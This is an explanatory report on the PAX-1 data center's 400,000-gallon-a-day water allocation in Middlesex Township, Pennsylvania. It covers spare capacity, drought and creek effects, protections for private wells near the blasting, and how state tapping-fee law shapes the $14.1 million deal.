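# The Middlesex Township data center water deal: 400,000 gallons a day for a Pennsylvania campus

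## What was agreed in Middlesex Township, and between whom?

PAX-1 is a data center campus planned for Middlesex Township in Cumberland County, Pennsylvania. By mid-February 2026, its developer had signed a $14.1 million agreement to connect it to the township's public water and sewer systems. The agreement lets PAX-1 take up to 400,000 gallons (about 1.5 million liters) of water per day, which is over 40% of the spare capacity the local water utility estimates it has on a day of peak demand.

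A data center is a building full of servers, computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Servers give off a lot of heat, and many data centers use water to remove it. The developer intends PAX-1 for cloud computing and artificial intelligence. Water is one part of a longer dispute in which residents have objected to PAX-1's noise, lighting and electricity demand, and to blasting on the site.

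### The township, the authority and the developer

A three-member Board of Supervisors governs the township, sets the zoning and votes on building plans. A separate public body, the Middlesex Township Municipal Authority (the authority), runs the water and sewer systems. The supervisors appoint its five board members, according to the authority's *Water & Sewer* page. Peter Lusardi chairs the authority, and his appointment runs until January 1, 2031 (Middlesex Township, 2026).

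The two bodies overlap. The authority's undated page lists Donald S. Geistwhite Jr. as treasurer, and he was also chairman of the supervisors in early 2026. Phil Neiderer, the supervisors' vice-chairman, has done most of the public explanation of the water allocation, though the authority made that decision and does not list him on its page.

The private party is Carlisle Development Partners LLC (the developer), which has its registered office in McLean, Virginia. When a member of the township's planning commission asked at a meeting on April 13, 2026, why the project had so many names, the developer's lawyer, Charles Courtney, explained that PAX-1 is the project and Carlisle Development Partners owns the land. The Middlesex Township Planning Commission's *Workshop Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that evening show that PowerHouse Data Centers and Pennsylvania Data Center Partners formed the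 company as a joint venture for this one project. Until late 2025, the developer also used the name Project Bolt, which appears in older reports.

*State senator profited from $30M property sale for a massive data center* (Young, 2026), published by Spotlight PA, traces the history of the land. Fred Kayne, a California developer, had owned most of the tract since the 1980s and had approval for about 1,000 homes on it, but the plan stalled in the Great Recession. Igal Feibush, who heads Pennsylvania Data Center Partners, became Kayne's partner in the property in 2017. He noticed the data center boom in 2023 and contacted PowerHouse, a Virginia real estate company. In June 2025 the joint venture bought Kayne's land, a little over 500 acres, for $30 million, so Feibush had a role on both sides of the sale. Press reports also give a price of $44 million, which is for the whole site.

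### The campus

PAX-1 would cover about 700 acres (693 in the township's legal papers, 715 in the press) off Country Club Road, some five miles northeast of Carlisle. In *Pennsylvania Digital 1*, the developer, Pennsylvania Data Center Partners, describes three campuses with more than four million square feet of floor space in total. Each campus would have a 450-megawatt substation, for a total of 1.35 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The developer sees room to expand to 1.8 gigawatts. The stated cost of $15 billion dates from the announcement of the joint venture in CommercialSearch's *PowerHouse JV to Build $15B Pennsylvania Data Center Hub*.

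Construction will take years. The developer advertises the first 450 megawatts for the second quarter of 2027 and the full 1.35 gigawatts for the second quarter of 2029. Courtney's traffic forecast for the planning commission ran from 2026 to 2032. The first phase, 1A, includes substations, an access road and similar works, but no data center buildings, according to the Middlesex Township Planning Commission's *Workshop Meeting Minutes* (2026) for February 23. It also involves moving one of the authority's water mains, which crosses the property. The first six data center buildings are part of the next phase, 1B.

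Early plans showed 18 buildings, six on each campus, and reports in January and February 2026 repeated that number. By April 13 it was 16. Justin Ross, who presents the engineering plans for the developer, gave the lower number when a resident asked whether the water limit had affected the layout. He said the engineers had fitted the layout to the water available, but he did not say outright that water was the reason for dropping two buildings. WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026), a Harrisburg radio station's report from September, also gives 16. The differing reports describe the same campus at different dates, and the 400,000 gpd stayed the same throughout.

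Nobody has publicly named a tenant. PowerHouse has predicted that the tenant will be a company such as Google, Amazon or Oracle, but that prediction doesn't commit any of them. In Middlesex Township's *Letter Agreement* (2026), dated September 2, the developer accepted that it may have to identify the prospective tenant for Phase 1B, but only after the township gives that phase final approval. The public may therefore not learn who will use the water until well after the authority has promised it.

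### From a letter to a signed agreement

The earliest document on water is a letter that Feibush sent to the authority on September 3, 2025. He wrote that the campus would store water on site and use "advanced cooling technologies" to even out its demand over the day and the seasons and keep its draw on the public system low. The developer did not necessarily regard 400,000 gpd as final. The authority was already developing a second municipal well, and Feibush wrote that once the well added capacity, "the project's allocation can be revisited and adjusted".

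The authority considered the request at a public meeting. GovTech's *Pennsylvania Community Works to Accommodate Data Center Water Needs*, a syndicated article from the Harrisburg news outlet PennLive, is the fullest account of it. The article places the meeting on a Thursday in October, and the authority meets on third Thursdays, so the date must have been October 16, 2025. The board members informally agreed that they could allocate water up to a daily cap of 400,000 gallons. The developer would pay to extend the water lines to the site. Lusardi said afterwards that the board had offered "a reasonable amount of water without overtaxing our resources".

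The developer settled on its request after the authority analyzed its own system and put its unused capacity at 910,000 gpd. Courtney told the meeting that the cooling system would be designed around the amount of water offered. So 400,000 gpd seems to have started as an estimate of what the utility could comfortably spare, and the engineers then had to design the campus around that amount. The figure is weak evidence of how much water a campus of this size would use without a limit.

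The board planned a formal vote for November 20, 2025. Later accounts suggest that the vote went as expected, but they do not give its date or terms. In January, after the supervisors had approved dividing the site into lots, WHP 580's *Plans Approved for 18-Building Data Center in Pennsylvania* reported that the authority had committed to reserving up to 400,000 gpd. Neiderer was less definite on February 4, when he told residents that the data center "has requested" about that much, according to the minutes in Middlesex Township's *Supervisor Meeting* (2026). By February 27 he was telling them that the authority had approved it, as Middlesex Township's *Workshop Meeting Agenda* (2026) shows.

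PennLive reported the signed agreement on Monday, February 16, between those two meetings. The progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) carried its figures to a national readership the same day, under the headline *Data Center Giant Secures $14 Million Deal*. Common Dreams did not name the other signatory, which was almost certainly the authority, since it runs both systems and grants the allocations. Common Dreams also did not report how long the reservation lasts, when the developer must pay, or what happens if the campus draws too much.

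Two other sums of about $14 million appear in the township's papers from later in 2026, and it is easy to mistake either for the water deal:

- Under Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026), the developer is to give the township $14 million in installments for purposes such as parks, public safety and tax relief.
- Under Middlesex Township's *Developer's Agreement* (2026), the developer must post $14,153,608.50 as security for roads, stormwater works and other improvements. This is a guarantee, which the township can call on if the developer fails to finish the work.

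The $14.1 million from February is for connecting to water and sewer, and Neiderer expected it to pay for projects unrelated to the data center.

### What Common Dreams took from PennLive

Common Dreams took nearly all the local details in its article from PennLive, which it credits. These include the signature, the price, the 18 buildings, the 400,000 gallons a day and the comparison with 2,367 dwelling units. The article's one quotation from a local official also comes from PennLive. Neiderer had told a planning commission meeting that the money would "fund a lot of projects that have already been in the books". Common Dreams introduced this as a claim that the revenue would more than make up for the massive amounts of water, but the quoted words are only about what the money would fund and don't compare it with the water.

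The opening sentence gives the figure of "over 40%" of the town's excess water without crediting PennLive. The arithmetic is sound, since 400,000 is 44% of the 910,000 gpd that PennLive had reported in the autumn. But the figure is easy to misstate. On February 27 a resident, Jean Martin, asked the supervisors about reports that the data center would use 40% of the township's water. Without the word "excess", that is a different and much more alarming claim. Neiderer answered that the reserve was nearly a million gallons a day.

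Common Dreams also cited a study in the journal *Nature Sustainability*, which found that data centers could soon consume as much water as 10 million Americans. It also cited a CNBC report that PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Pennsylvania, expects to fall six gigawatts short of its reliability requirements in 2027. These findings help explain why a local utility contract made national news, but they are not evidence about the wells in Middlesex Township.

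### Reserving water, drawing it and consuming it

The headline has the developer securing a deal to "consume" the water, and that word blurs several quantities that utilities and regulators keep apart.

An **allocation** is the most water a customer may draw from the system in a day, and it stays reserved whether or not the customer uses it. For example, Neiderer told residents that the earlier housing development on the PAX-1 land had an allotment of about 250,000 gpd. Construction of the housing stopped when the data center developer bought the land, so most of that allotment must have gone unused. Most of PAX-1's own 400,000 gpd will also go unused for some years, while the first buildings go up.

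Under current plans, PAX-1 would make no **withdrawals**, meaning it would take no water directly from a well, river or lake. It would buy treated water from the authority like any other customer. The authority pumps groundwater from its own wells, none of them close to the site. Tom Ryan, a member of the planning commission, said at the April 13 meeting that the water would come from the authority and not from the Conodoguinet Creek, which runs beside the property, and that the plans include no wells.

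**Consumptive use** is water that does not return to the river basin, mostly because it evaporates. Ross gave figures for a rough calculation of it on April 13. After Phil Neiderer pointed out that 400,000 gallons is the maximum intake and differs from the discharge, Ross replied that he expected about 273,000 gallons of effluent (wastewater that leaves through the public sewer). He added that there might be little or no flow in either direction in winter.

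| Gallons per day | A day at the limit | A winter day |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Water drawn from the authority | 400,000 | little or none |
| Wastewater returned to the sewer | about 273,000 | little or none |
| Consumptive use | about 127,000 | little or none |

Ross's figures of 400,000 gallons in and 273,000 out imply that the campus would consume 127,000 gallons, a little under a third of its intake, on the days it draws the most water. This estimate assumes that both figures describe the same day, and storage makes it less certain, because a campus with full tanks can evaporate more water on a hot afternoon than it takes from the main. Ross also stressed that the system does not "lose" water. That may be true in winter, but on a day with those flows the system must lose the difference unless tanks store it.

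The 400,000-gallon figure still matters more for the authority's other customers, because water sent to the sewer does not return to the authority's mains, and the authority must be able to deliver the full allocation on any day the campus requests it. The smaller figure for consumptive use matters more for the creek and the people downstream.

The comparison with homes uses the **dwelling unit equivalent**, the daily water use that a utility assigns to one home so that it can measure large customers on the same scale. Dividing 400,000 gpd by 2,367 units gives about 169 gallons per home per day. Common Dreams described the 400,000 gpd as enough water for over 2,300 homes, which fairly describes the reservation. WHP 580 called it the consumption of 2,367 homes, which would be accurate only on a day when PAX-1 drew its full entitlement, and only if "consumption" means water through the meter.

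## Does the township have this much water to spare?

The authority estimates that the township has enough water to spare. It counts 910,000 gpd as unused at times of peak demand, and PAX-1's 400,000 gpd would leave 510,000 gpd of that. The PennLive article that GovTech carried reported this estimate without the well yields, demand figures or drought assumptions behind it, so outsiders cannot check it.

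### What the 44% measures

The 44% behind the "over 40%" in the Common Dreams article is a share only of the water that nobody uses on a busy day. The authority's total supply also includes everything its existing customers take on that day. If those customers take D gallons, PAX-1's share of the total supply is

400,000 ÷ (910,000 + D)

This share must be below 44%, because D is greater than zero. The exact share depends on D, which appears in neither the PennLive article nor the authority's latest annual water report. The table below uses three illustrative values of D, which are not estimates of the authority's real demand.

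| Assumed peak demand today (D), gpd | Total supply, gpd | PAX-1's share of total supply | PAX-1's share of peak-day deliveries | Drop in total supply that would use up the last 510,000 gpd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1,410,000 | 28% | 44% | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,910,000 | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| 1,500,000 | 2,410,000 | 17% | 21% | 21% |

"Peak-day deliveries" means all the water the authority would send to customers on a peak day, with PAX-1 taking its full 400,000 gpd.

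In February, resident Jean Martin asked about reports that the data center would use 40% of the township's water. If that means 40% of total supply, the figure is almost certainly wrong. For it to be right, existing customers would have to use only 90,000 gpd at peak, enough for about 530 homes at the authority's rate of 169 gallons a day each. One resident said two neighborhoods near the creek, The Meadows and Country Manor, have about 600 homes between them, and the township also has hotels and truck stops.

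Her figure could still be right as a share of deliveries. If existing customers take 600,000 gpd at peak, PAX-1 at its limit would receive 40% of the water the authority delivers that day. Even with the highest demand in the table, the campus would receive a fifth, which would probably make it the authority's largest customer by a wide margin.

### Where the water comes from

The authority's customers get their water from three wells, and the authority owns only one of them. It buys the rest of its supply from the South Middleton Township Municipal Authority, the utility of a neighboring township. Middlesex Township Municipal Authority's *2025 Annual Drinking Water Quality Report* (2026) describes all three:

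| Well | Aquifer | History |
|---|---|---|
| South Middleton No. 1 | Tomstown | Developed in 1972 |
| South Middleton No. 2 | Elbrook | Developed in 1975 |
| Middlesex No. 1 | Rockdale Run | Built in 2004, in use since July 2010 |

Middlesex Township (1984) passed an ordinance ratifying a water service agreement with South Middleton, along with a second agreement on the pipes to carry the water. The authority began using its own well only in 2010, so it seems to have bought all its water until then.

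An aquifer is a body of rock or sediment that holds enough water to supply wells. These three are all limestone or dolomite, which fits the hard water the developer's engineers found when they tested the supply. Water moves through this kind of rock along cracks that it has slowly widened by dissolving the stone. A well that hits a large crack can yield a lot of water, while another nearby may yield little.

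General statements about the area's water are therefore not much help. The Cumberland County Planning Department's *Planning for Data Centers*, a guide for local governments, describes the county's surface water and groundwater as abundant and sufficient for every type of data center. This description appears in a list of reasons data centers come to the county, and the guide gives no well yields.

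The guide's advice on evidence is more useful. The planners recommend that every applicant submit an analysis of how much water the data center needs, whether the source is public or private. If consumptive use averages 20,000 gpd or more over 30 days, they also recommend requiring proof of approval from the Susquehanna River Basin Commission (SRBC), the interstate body that regulates large water uses in the basin. PAX-1 could pass that threshold in summer, since it would consume about 127,000 gpd on a day at its limit. According to Middlesex Township's minutes for July 1, 2026, however, Neiderer told residents that the SRBC had said municipal water use needs no permit.

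For a data center that relies on a nonpublic source, such as its own wells, the guide also calls for a feasibility study. The study should establish the source's long-term safe yield, or how much water it can provide year after year without being depleted, and the effect on nearby wells and streams. A data center on a public system, as PAX-1 would be, instead submits documentation that the utility will supply the water. The evidence that the public system's wells can sustain PAX-1's demand therefore comes mainly from the authority's analysis.

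### What an estimate of spare capacity depends on

The water system's unused capacity is the most it can supply in a day minus the most its customers use in a day. The authority has to make several judgments to calculate it.

A well can supply only the smallest of what its permit allows, what it yields in a dry year, and what its pump and treatment equipment can handle. A well with a permit for one million gpd adds only 600,000 gpd to the supply if that is all its pump can lift. Engineers often calculate capacity with the largest well or pump out of service, so that a breakdown in July does not leave people without water. The PennLive article doesn't indicate whether the authority did this, which would greatly change the result because the authority has only one well of its own.

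Lusardi's public remarks in October 2025 didn't make clear whether the 910,000 gpd includes water purchased from South Middleton. If it does, some of the spare capacity depends on a contract and on how much water South Middleton's own customers need. If the figure covers only the authority's own well, the purchased water would be additional supply. This is probably the most important question to ask the authority about its estimate.

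Water quality can also limit supply. The authority's annual report lists nitrate, which comes mainly from fertilizer and septic tanks, at 8.0 to 8.7 parts per million in the Middlesex system in 2025. The legal limit is 10, above which nitrate is dangerous to infants under six months. South Middleton's water had 3.2 to 4.2. The authority broke no standard, but the comparison suggests that its own well carries more nitrate than the water it buys. If so, meeting PAX-1's demand mostly by pumping that well harder would leave the authority with less of the cleaner water to mix in. It might then have to remove nitrate before it could rely on the well's full yield.

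On the demand side, the result depends on which day the authority counts as the peak. It could use the highest day of last summer, the highest day on record or an average of several high days. If existing customers use one million gpd on a typical peak day and 20% more in an unusually hot, dry summer, the unused capacity would fall from 910,000 to 710,000 gpd, leaving 310,000 after PAX-1's share. The campus would still have its water, but the margin for everyone else would be much smaller than the published figure.

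The authority was right to measure against peak demand rather than average demand. The county planners note that data centers use more water in summer, when cooling needs increase, and households water their lawns and gardens in the same weeks. An annual average would not show this overlap, because Justin Ross, the developer's engineer, expects the campus to use almost no water in winter. Storage tanks on the site could only partly reduce the summer peak.

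The authority has also promised water that it has not yet delivered. PennLive described the 910,000 gpd as capacity that is unused "at present", which, read literally, includes water reserved for unfinished projects. The only large promise on record is roughly 250,000 gpd for the earlier housing plan on the PAX-1 land. If that reservation lapsed with the plan, PAX-1 adds only about 150,000 gpd to what the authority had already committed to this property. That would be a good argument for the developer, since the authority was apparently willing to send more than half as much water to the same land before anyone proposed a data center there.

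The remaining 510,000 gpd would supply about 3,000 homes. In July 2026 the township's zoning officer reported permits for seven new homes in a month. At that rate, if every new home used public water, it would take about 36 years to use the remaining supply. One month is a poor basis for a forecast, but home building alone seems unlikely to require any of PAX-1's allocation soon. Another large commercial customer is a greater risk to the reserve.

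Spare capacity also doesn't guarantee good pressure at every tap, because pressure depends on pipes, pumps and storage tanks. Dan Higgins, who lives on Elizabeth Way, asked the planning commission on April 13 whether the allocation would affect the flow to nearby homes. Charles Courtney, the developer's lawyer, answered that the authority had set the amount to maintain an adequate supply for the community. That is a reasonable account of the authority's intent, but it can't replace a calculation of pressure in the mains.

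Residents of Country Manor, a mobile home park across the creek from the site, complained of water problems in spring 2026. According to Middlesex Township's June 3 minutes, the low pressure came from two breaks in private water lines, which the park had repaired. The park owns its internal system, and the authority supplies water only as far as the meter. The low pressure is therefore not evidence that the authority was short of water, and PAX-1 had no data center buildings in operation that could have contributed to it.

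### The second well

The authority's estimate does not include the second municipal well. Lusardi said in October 2025 that the well could come into service later this decade. At a Middlesex Township meeting on July 1, 2026, Donald Geistwhite, who represents the supervisors at the authority, reported that the project was awaiting a permit from the SRBC. The minutes do not give the well's capacity or an opening date.

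The Susquehanna River Basin Commission (SRBC) reviews new withdrawals that average 100,000 gallons a day or more over 30 days. Its *Aquifer Testing Guidance* (2021) requires an applicant for a new groundwater withdrawal to run an aquifer test before applying, or to evaluate existing data if they are suitable. In an aquifer test, engineers pump the well steadily for a long period and measure how far the water level falls in that well and others nearby. If the authority had applied by July, it should already have had good evidence of how much the second well can yield.

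Those results would also help show whether the two wells draw on the same part of the aquifer. If they do, pumping one could lower the water level in the other, and the second well would add less than its own yield to the total. Any effect of this pumping on private wells would appear near the municipal wells, not the data center.

The authority estimates that the existing sources could supply PAX-1's full allocation without the second well. That well would mainly serve as a backup if the first one failed and provide a larger margin in a dry year. It is uncertain how much of that margin other customers would keep, because the developer has reserved the option to ask for more water once the well is running.

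### What happens in a drought?

At the supervisors' workshop on February 27, 2026, Jean Martin pointed to drought conditions and asked whether residents would have to conserve water while the data center continued operating. Middlesex Township recorded two answers in its minutes.

Neiderer gave the size of the reserve, and according to the minutes, the township has never ordered residents to conserve water. That record is reassuring, but it covers a period when the authority had no customer entitled to 400,000 gpd and had a single supply of its own for only about 15 years.

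Zachary Zook, the township manager, said that a request to conserve might come from the state rather than the township, and that the authority then has to run extra water because the water in its lines must meet a certain standard. He seems to have been describing a common problem for utilities. Chlorine fades as water sits in the mains, so when customers use less, the utility may have to flush the pipes to keep the water fresh. A large, steady customer could reduce that problem. But Martin had asked who would have to conserve, and Zook's point was about the side effects of conservation.

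Pennsylvania declares droughts in three stages. During a drought watch or warning, the state asks for voluntary cuts in water use. During a drought emergency, which the governor proclaims, limits are mandatory and apply first to nonessential uses such as watering lawns and washing cars. A utility that runs short can also seek restrictions for its own customers.

Under rules of this kind, households could well face limits on outdoor watering while PAX-1 kept cooling its servers, as Martin feared. The state would be unlikely to group cooling with nonessential uses such as washing a car. The authority could prevent this by lowering the campus's daily cap in a drought, but nobody mentioned such a provision on February 27.

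At the Middlesex Township Planning Commission's April meeting, Courtney, a representative of the developer, was asked what would happen if PAX-1 used more than its allowance. He said operations would have to shut down if the water supply were insufficient, according to the minutes. That would put the risk of a shortage on the data center, but he did not say that the campus would cut back before households did in a drought if its allowance stayed the same.

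By the authority's estimate, a drought would have to cut supply by more than 510,000 gpd before it fell short of customers' needs on a peak day with PAX-1 at its limit. In the table's middle case, that is a 27% drop. A drought would probably also raise demand, and if existing customers used 10% more than usual, a drop of about 21% would use up the margin. The margin is larger than these examples suggest if the estimate already accounts for dry years, as a well-designed one would, and smaller if it uses yields from a wet year.

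### The Conodoguinet Creek

PAX-1 would not take water directly from the Conodoguinet Creek, which supplies drinking water to some towns downstream, and the developer doesn't plan to discharge into it.

Wes Beard, a member of the planning commission, wanted a written promise that the developer would not drill wells on the site. Ross told him that the ground is shale, which might support small domestic wells but not one large enough for the project. Bud Grove, the township engineer, asked for a clear restriction on all the plans anyway. By July 1, Courtney was telling the supervisors that restrictive covenants, which are binding conditions attached to the land, would prohibit wells on the property. The covenants would be stronger protection than the shale alone, because they would still apply if the owner or the cooling design changed.

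PAX-1 could still affect the creek indirectly. Groundwater in the valley feeds springs and streams, so when the authority pumps from a well, it may take water that would otherwise have reached the creek. Some of that water would return as treated wastewater, so the relevant figure is the roughly 127,000 gpd that the campus would consume at its limit.

The Carlisle Water Treatment Plant takes about 3.41 million gpd from the creek to supply parts of Carlisle and two neighboring townships, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *NPDES Permit Fact Sheet* (2024). PAX-1's consumption at the limit would be a little under 4% of that, or about 0.2 cubic feet (roughly 1.5 gallons) per second. Only part of this loss would come out of the creek at any one time, since pumping can take weeks or months to affect a stream.

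So PAX-1 is unlikely to drain the creek by itself. But the campus would evaporate the most water in hot weather, when creeks tend to be low. Regulators already pay attention to the creek's flow. When planning commission members suggested cooling the data center with treated wastewater, Ross replied that the Carlisle treatment plant has to discharge a minimum amount to the creek to keep its level up.

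The creek has other users too. Earl Beam, who lives on Country Club Road, told the supervisors on July 1 that he was worried about low water and asked how much the country club withdraws from the creek. Neiderer referred him to the authority. Beam wasn't asking about PAX-1, but his question shows a weakness in judging each project separately, because several small losses can add up to one that matters. A useful study would compare the total loss with the creek's flow in a dry summer.

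### Private wells near the blasting

Some people near the site have their own wells, so the authority's spare capacity doesn't affect them. A ban on wells at PAX-1 would keep the campus from pumping the groundwater beneath their land. Their main worry is the blasting that contractors use to break up rock. Vibration can loosen sediment, making well water cloudy, and can shift the cracks that carry water to a well.

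Residents pressed this point for months. On April 13 Beam asked who would be responsible if something went wrong with a private well. Another resident raised the risk to wells on April 24, according to township minutes. In June Viola Byerly, also of Country Club Road, complained to the supervisors that residents had no clear contact or enforceable protection. On July 1 Courtney described the developer's offer to test and repair wells as a voluntary commitment.

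The offer then became part of a side letter, which Middlesex Township (2026) put on its agenda for a possible vote on September 2. The township's copy of the letter has blank signature lines. Under its terms, the township may impose the following duties on the developer as a condition of approving any future final plan:

- **Who qualifies:** The developer must offer an agreement to every willing owner of a water supply well within 1,500 feet of its blasting.
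- **Testing:** A contractor must survey the well and test it at least three times, with tests both before further blasting and after the blasting ends. The tests cover the well's yield and the quality of its water.
- **Results:** The owner and the township must receive the results of each survey within 15 days after the developer gets them.
- **Repair:** If testing reveals that blasting has reduced the quantity or quality of the water, the developer must repair or replace the well.
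- **Cost:** The developer pays for all of this.

These terms improve on a verbal promise, and including yield is important because a well can run low while its water stays clean. The main weakness is timing. Residents were already feeling the blasts in April, when Ross told them he did not expect the blasting to continue beyond the summer. The letter, dated September 2, requires a first test only before "further" blasting. If blasting damaged a well in the spring, an autumn test could record the damaged condition as the starting point. Owners with older test results or pump records would have a better chance of showing a change.

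The letter from Middlesex Township is also inconsistent about its water quality standard. It lists eight things to test for: lead, nitrate, nitrite, total coliform bacteria, *E. coli*, pH, suspended solids and turbidity (cloudiness). But it later bases the duty to repair on drinking water standards for "each of the six parameters". The six may exclude pH and suspended solids, which don't have federal health-based limits, or the number may be left over from an earlier draft. Either way, an owner whose water became gritty or more acidic might have to argue about whether the repair clause applies.

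The repair clause also leaves room for dispute about causes. A well can lose water because of a dry season, an aging pump or a neighbor's new well, and the letter does not name an independent expert to decide whether blasting was responsible. Nor does it define how much yield a well must lose to count as damaged. Radon, which Byerly had mentioned in June, is not on the list of tests. The arrangement does not cover owners more than 1,500 feet from the blasting.

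## What does the $14.1 million pay for, and what else does the township gain?

The $14.1 million almost certainly consists of tapping fees, the one-time charges a new customer pays to connect to a public water or sewer system and reserve capacity in it. If so, the money goes to the authority, which may spend it only on water and sewer work. The township expects a separate $14 million from the developer, plus a share of new taxes.

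The $14.1 million appears to be tapping fees, although Common Dreams didn't explain what kind of charge it is or how it divides between water and sewer. GovTech's article on the authority's October 2025 discussion of the request referred to the revenue the authority would receive from the project's "connection fees". State law allows an authority few other charges for a connection, and the price per home is close to what other authorities charge.

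### How the law sets a tapping fee

*Purposes and powers*, the section of Pennsylvania's Municipality Authorities Act that covers fees, bars bodies like the authority from imposing connection fees, tapping fees or similar charges except as the act allows. The authority therefore couldn't sell its spare water to a $15 billion project for whatever the developer would pay.

An authority may charge for the pipe between its main and the property line, and for the pipe from there to the building if it installs that pipe itself. The tapping fee is separate and pays for a share of the whole system. Its largest parts are usually a capacity part, which covers wells, treatment, storage and large mains, and a distribution or collection part, which covers local mains and pumping stations. An authority can add a part for facilities that serve one area or group of customers, and another to repay whoever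 built a particular facility.

For the capacity part, the usual calculation goes like this:

1. Add up what the existing facilities cost, adjusted to today's prices.
2. Leave out anything a developer or a grant paid for, and in most cases subtract outstanding debt.
3. Divide by the number of gallons a day the system can handle.
4. Multiply by the gallons a day the new customer needs.

Suppose a water system cost $40 million in today's prices, carries $5 million of debt and can supply two million gpd. The most its authority could charge for capacity is $17.50 per gallon of daily use, or about $2,960 for a home using 169 gallons. A customer reserving 400,000 gpd would pay up to $7 million. (These are invented figures, not estimates for Middlesex.)

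Wallace (2026) explained in *The Bluffs at Glade Path, L.P. v. Center Township Sanitary Authority*, a Pennsylvania Commonwealth Court opinion, that the limit is meant to keep a new customer from paying more per unit than the authority's own cost per unit. An authority can use tapping fees to recover what it spent on capacity, but not to profit from it.

The same law probably explains the 169 gallons. It generally limits the water capacity assigned to a new home to 65 gallons per person per day, multiplied by the average household size. For a household of 2.6 people, the limit is 169 gallons. That formula is for homes. For a commercial customer, the Pennsylvania Municipal Authorities Association's *Questions & Answers Tapping Fees* suggests using meter size or the capacity the customer will need, as long as the calculation has a "reasonable and rational basis".

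### About $5,960 per home

The $14.1 million comes to about $5,960 for each of the 2,367 dwelling unit equivalents, covering both water and sewer. The developer is paying $35.25 per gallon of daily water allocation, with the sewer connection included.

Other authorities' fees give a sense of scale. The court opinion in the *Glade Path* case lists the charges in Center Township, in western Pennsylvania. Another water and sewer authority's *2025 Fee Schedule* lists much higher charges. Lower Swatara Township's *Rates and Fees* lists only a sewer charge, in effect since 2016.

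| Tapping fee per home or equivalent | Water | Sewer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAX-1, from the $14.1 million | not published | not published | about $5,960 |
| Center Township | $1,500 | $3,950 | $5,450 |
| *2025 Fee Schedule* | $4,500 | $6,300 | $10,800 |
| Lower Swatara Township | | $3,650 | |

PAX-1 seems to be paying an ordinary price, toward the lower end of this small sample. The comparison is rough, because authorities assign different amounts of water to a home and their systems cost different amounts to build. The authority's own fee resolution is a better check. By law, the authority must let the public inspect an itemized calculation of the maximum for each part of the fee.

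The sewer share is harder to estimate. The authority may have charged sewer fees on only the 273,000 gallons of wastewater a day that Justin Ross, the developer's engineer, expects at peak. At 169 gallons per unit, that is about 1,615 units. If the water and sewer fees per unit were equal, each would be about $3,540, and a home paying both would owe about $7,080 instead of $5,960.

It is also unclear how much sewer capacity the developer had to buy. At a township workshop on June 26, 2026, Hilda Vazquez, a resident, asked about old sewer agreements she had obtained through public records requests. Mark Carpenter, the zoning officer, said they had reserved capacity for housing and no longer applied. Keith Brenneman, the township's solicitor, said he understood that the developer had acquired the existing capacity rights with the land, according to the township's minutes. If Brenneman is right,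 and an earlier owner had already paid for that capacity, the sewer part of the $14.1 million could be smaller than the published volumes suggest. Brenneman offered to review the documents.

Tapping fees are normally due when the customer applies for a connection, but the two sides can agree on another date. An authority may refuse to guarantee capacity until the customer has paid or posted security. If the developer pays building by building, the total could change, because the law applies the fee schedule in effect at the time of payment.

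### Pipes and monthly bills are extra

The $14.1 million doesn't cover the water PAX-1 will use. The authority can bill the campus for metered water and sewer service on top of the tapping fees, just as it bills a household.

The $14.1 million does not pay for the new pipes to the site either. The developer must extend the water lines and upgrade the sewer between the site and the existing main near Route 11, Carpenter said in June 2026. The sewer work includes a pumping station and the replacement of parts of the line, and Carpenter said it would provide enough capacity for the surrounding development too. The developer also holds the permit for moving the water main that crosses its land, according to the Pennsylvania DEP's *General Permit Acknowledgment* (2025).

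Building the pipes doesn't automatically entitle a developer to a share of the tapping fees. In the *Glade Path* case, a developer that had built sewer and water lines at its own expense wanted the fees that buyers in its project had paid. The court ruled against it, partly because it had no reimbursement agreement with either authority. However, an authority can let a developer build some facilities instead of paying all or part of a tapping fee. Whether the $14.1 million already reflects such a credit depends on the terms of the February agreement.

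### Can the money fund projects "unrelated to the data center"?

Phil Neiderer, the supervisors' vice-chairman, called the projects the $14.1 million would fund "completely unrelated to the data center". That can be true of water and sewer projects, but not of a road, a park or a police car.

The restriction comes from another section of the Municipality Authorities Act, which FindLaw reproduces. An authority may spend its money only on services or projects directly related to its mission. The exceptions are narrow and include gifts of up to $1,000 to nonprofit community groups and agreements to buy and use equipment jointly. If an authority breaks the rule, any ratepayer can sue in county court to make the recipient return the money.

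WHYY's *Pa. limits towns from tapping municipal authorities* describes the practice that concerned lawmakers. Towns short of cash had been taking transfers from the authorities they created, which had a steady income from user fees. In Middlesex, the supervisors appoint the authority's board, so the restriction is an important protection for its customers. Sharing a genuine cost is different from taking a transfer. In June 2026, for example, the township planned to split the $5,325 bill for new door-card readers at its municipal building with the authority, if the authority agreed.

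The authority has a lot of freedom in how it spends the fee on water and sewer work. The Pennsylvania Municipal Authorities Association advises that tapping fees carry no spending restrictions beyond those on an authority's revenue in general. The authority couldn't include the cost of upgrading a pipe that serves only existing customers when it calculated PAX-1's fee, but it could spend the fee on that upgrade. Neiderer's claim is reasonable if this is what he meant.

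An authority has less freedom in how it spends money collected for a future facility. It can include a planned well in its fee if the cost is in its budget or five-year capital plan and it has taken at least two concrete steps, such as obtaining a permit and commissioning an engineering study. It must then account for that portion separately and spend it on the well or a substitute. If it abandons the plan, or the well isn't in service within seven years of the fee resolution, it must refund the payer.

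The project Neiderer described as already in the books is probably the authority's second well, which the authority was working on before anyone proposed the data center. But calling the well "completely unrelated" to the data center would be an overstatement, because the developer has said it may ask for more water once the well opens.

### Do existing customers come out ahead?

Peter Lusardi, the authority's chairman, called the deal "a good thing for our customers" in October 2025. He said the fees could help cover the authority's capital costs for several years. Without that money, the authority would have to raise rates, borrow or find other new customers to pay those costs.

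In the short run, he is probably right. The authority would receive $14.1 million for unused capacity, and PAX-1's bills would help cover the system's running costs. Lower Swatara charges $60 a month for each unit of 217 gpd of sewer use. At that rate, 273,000 gpd of wastewater would bring in about $900,000 a year if it flowed all year. The actual amount would depend on Middlesex's rates, and bills based on metered flow would drop in winter.

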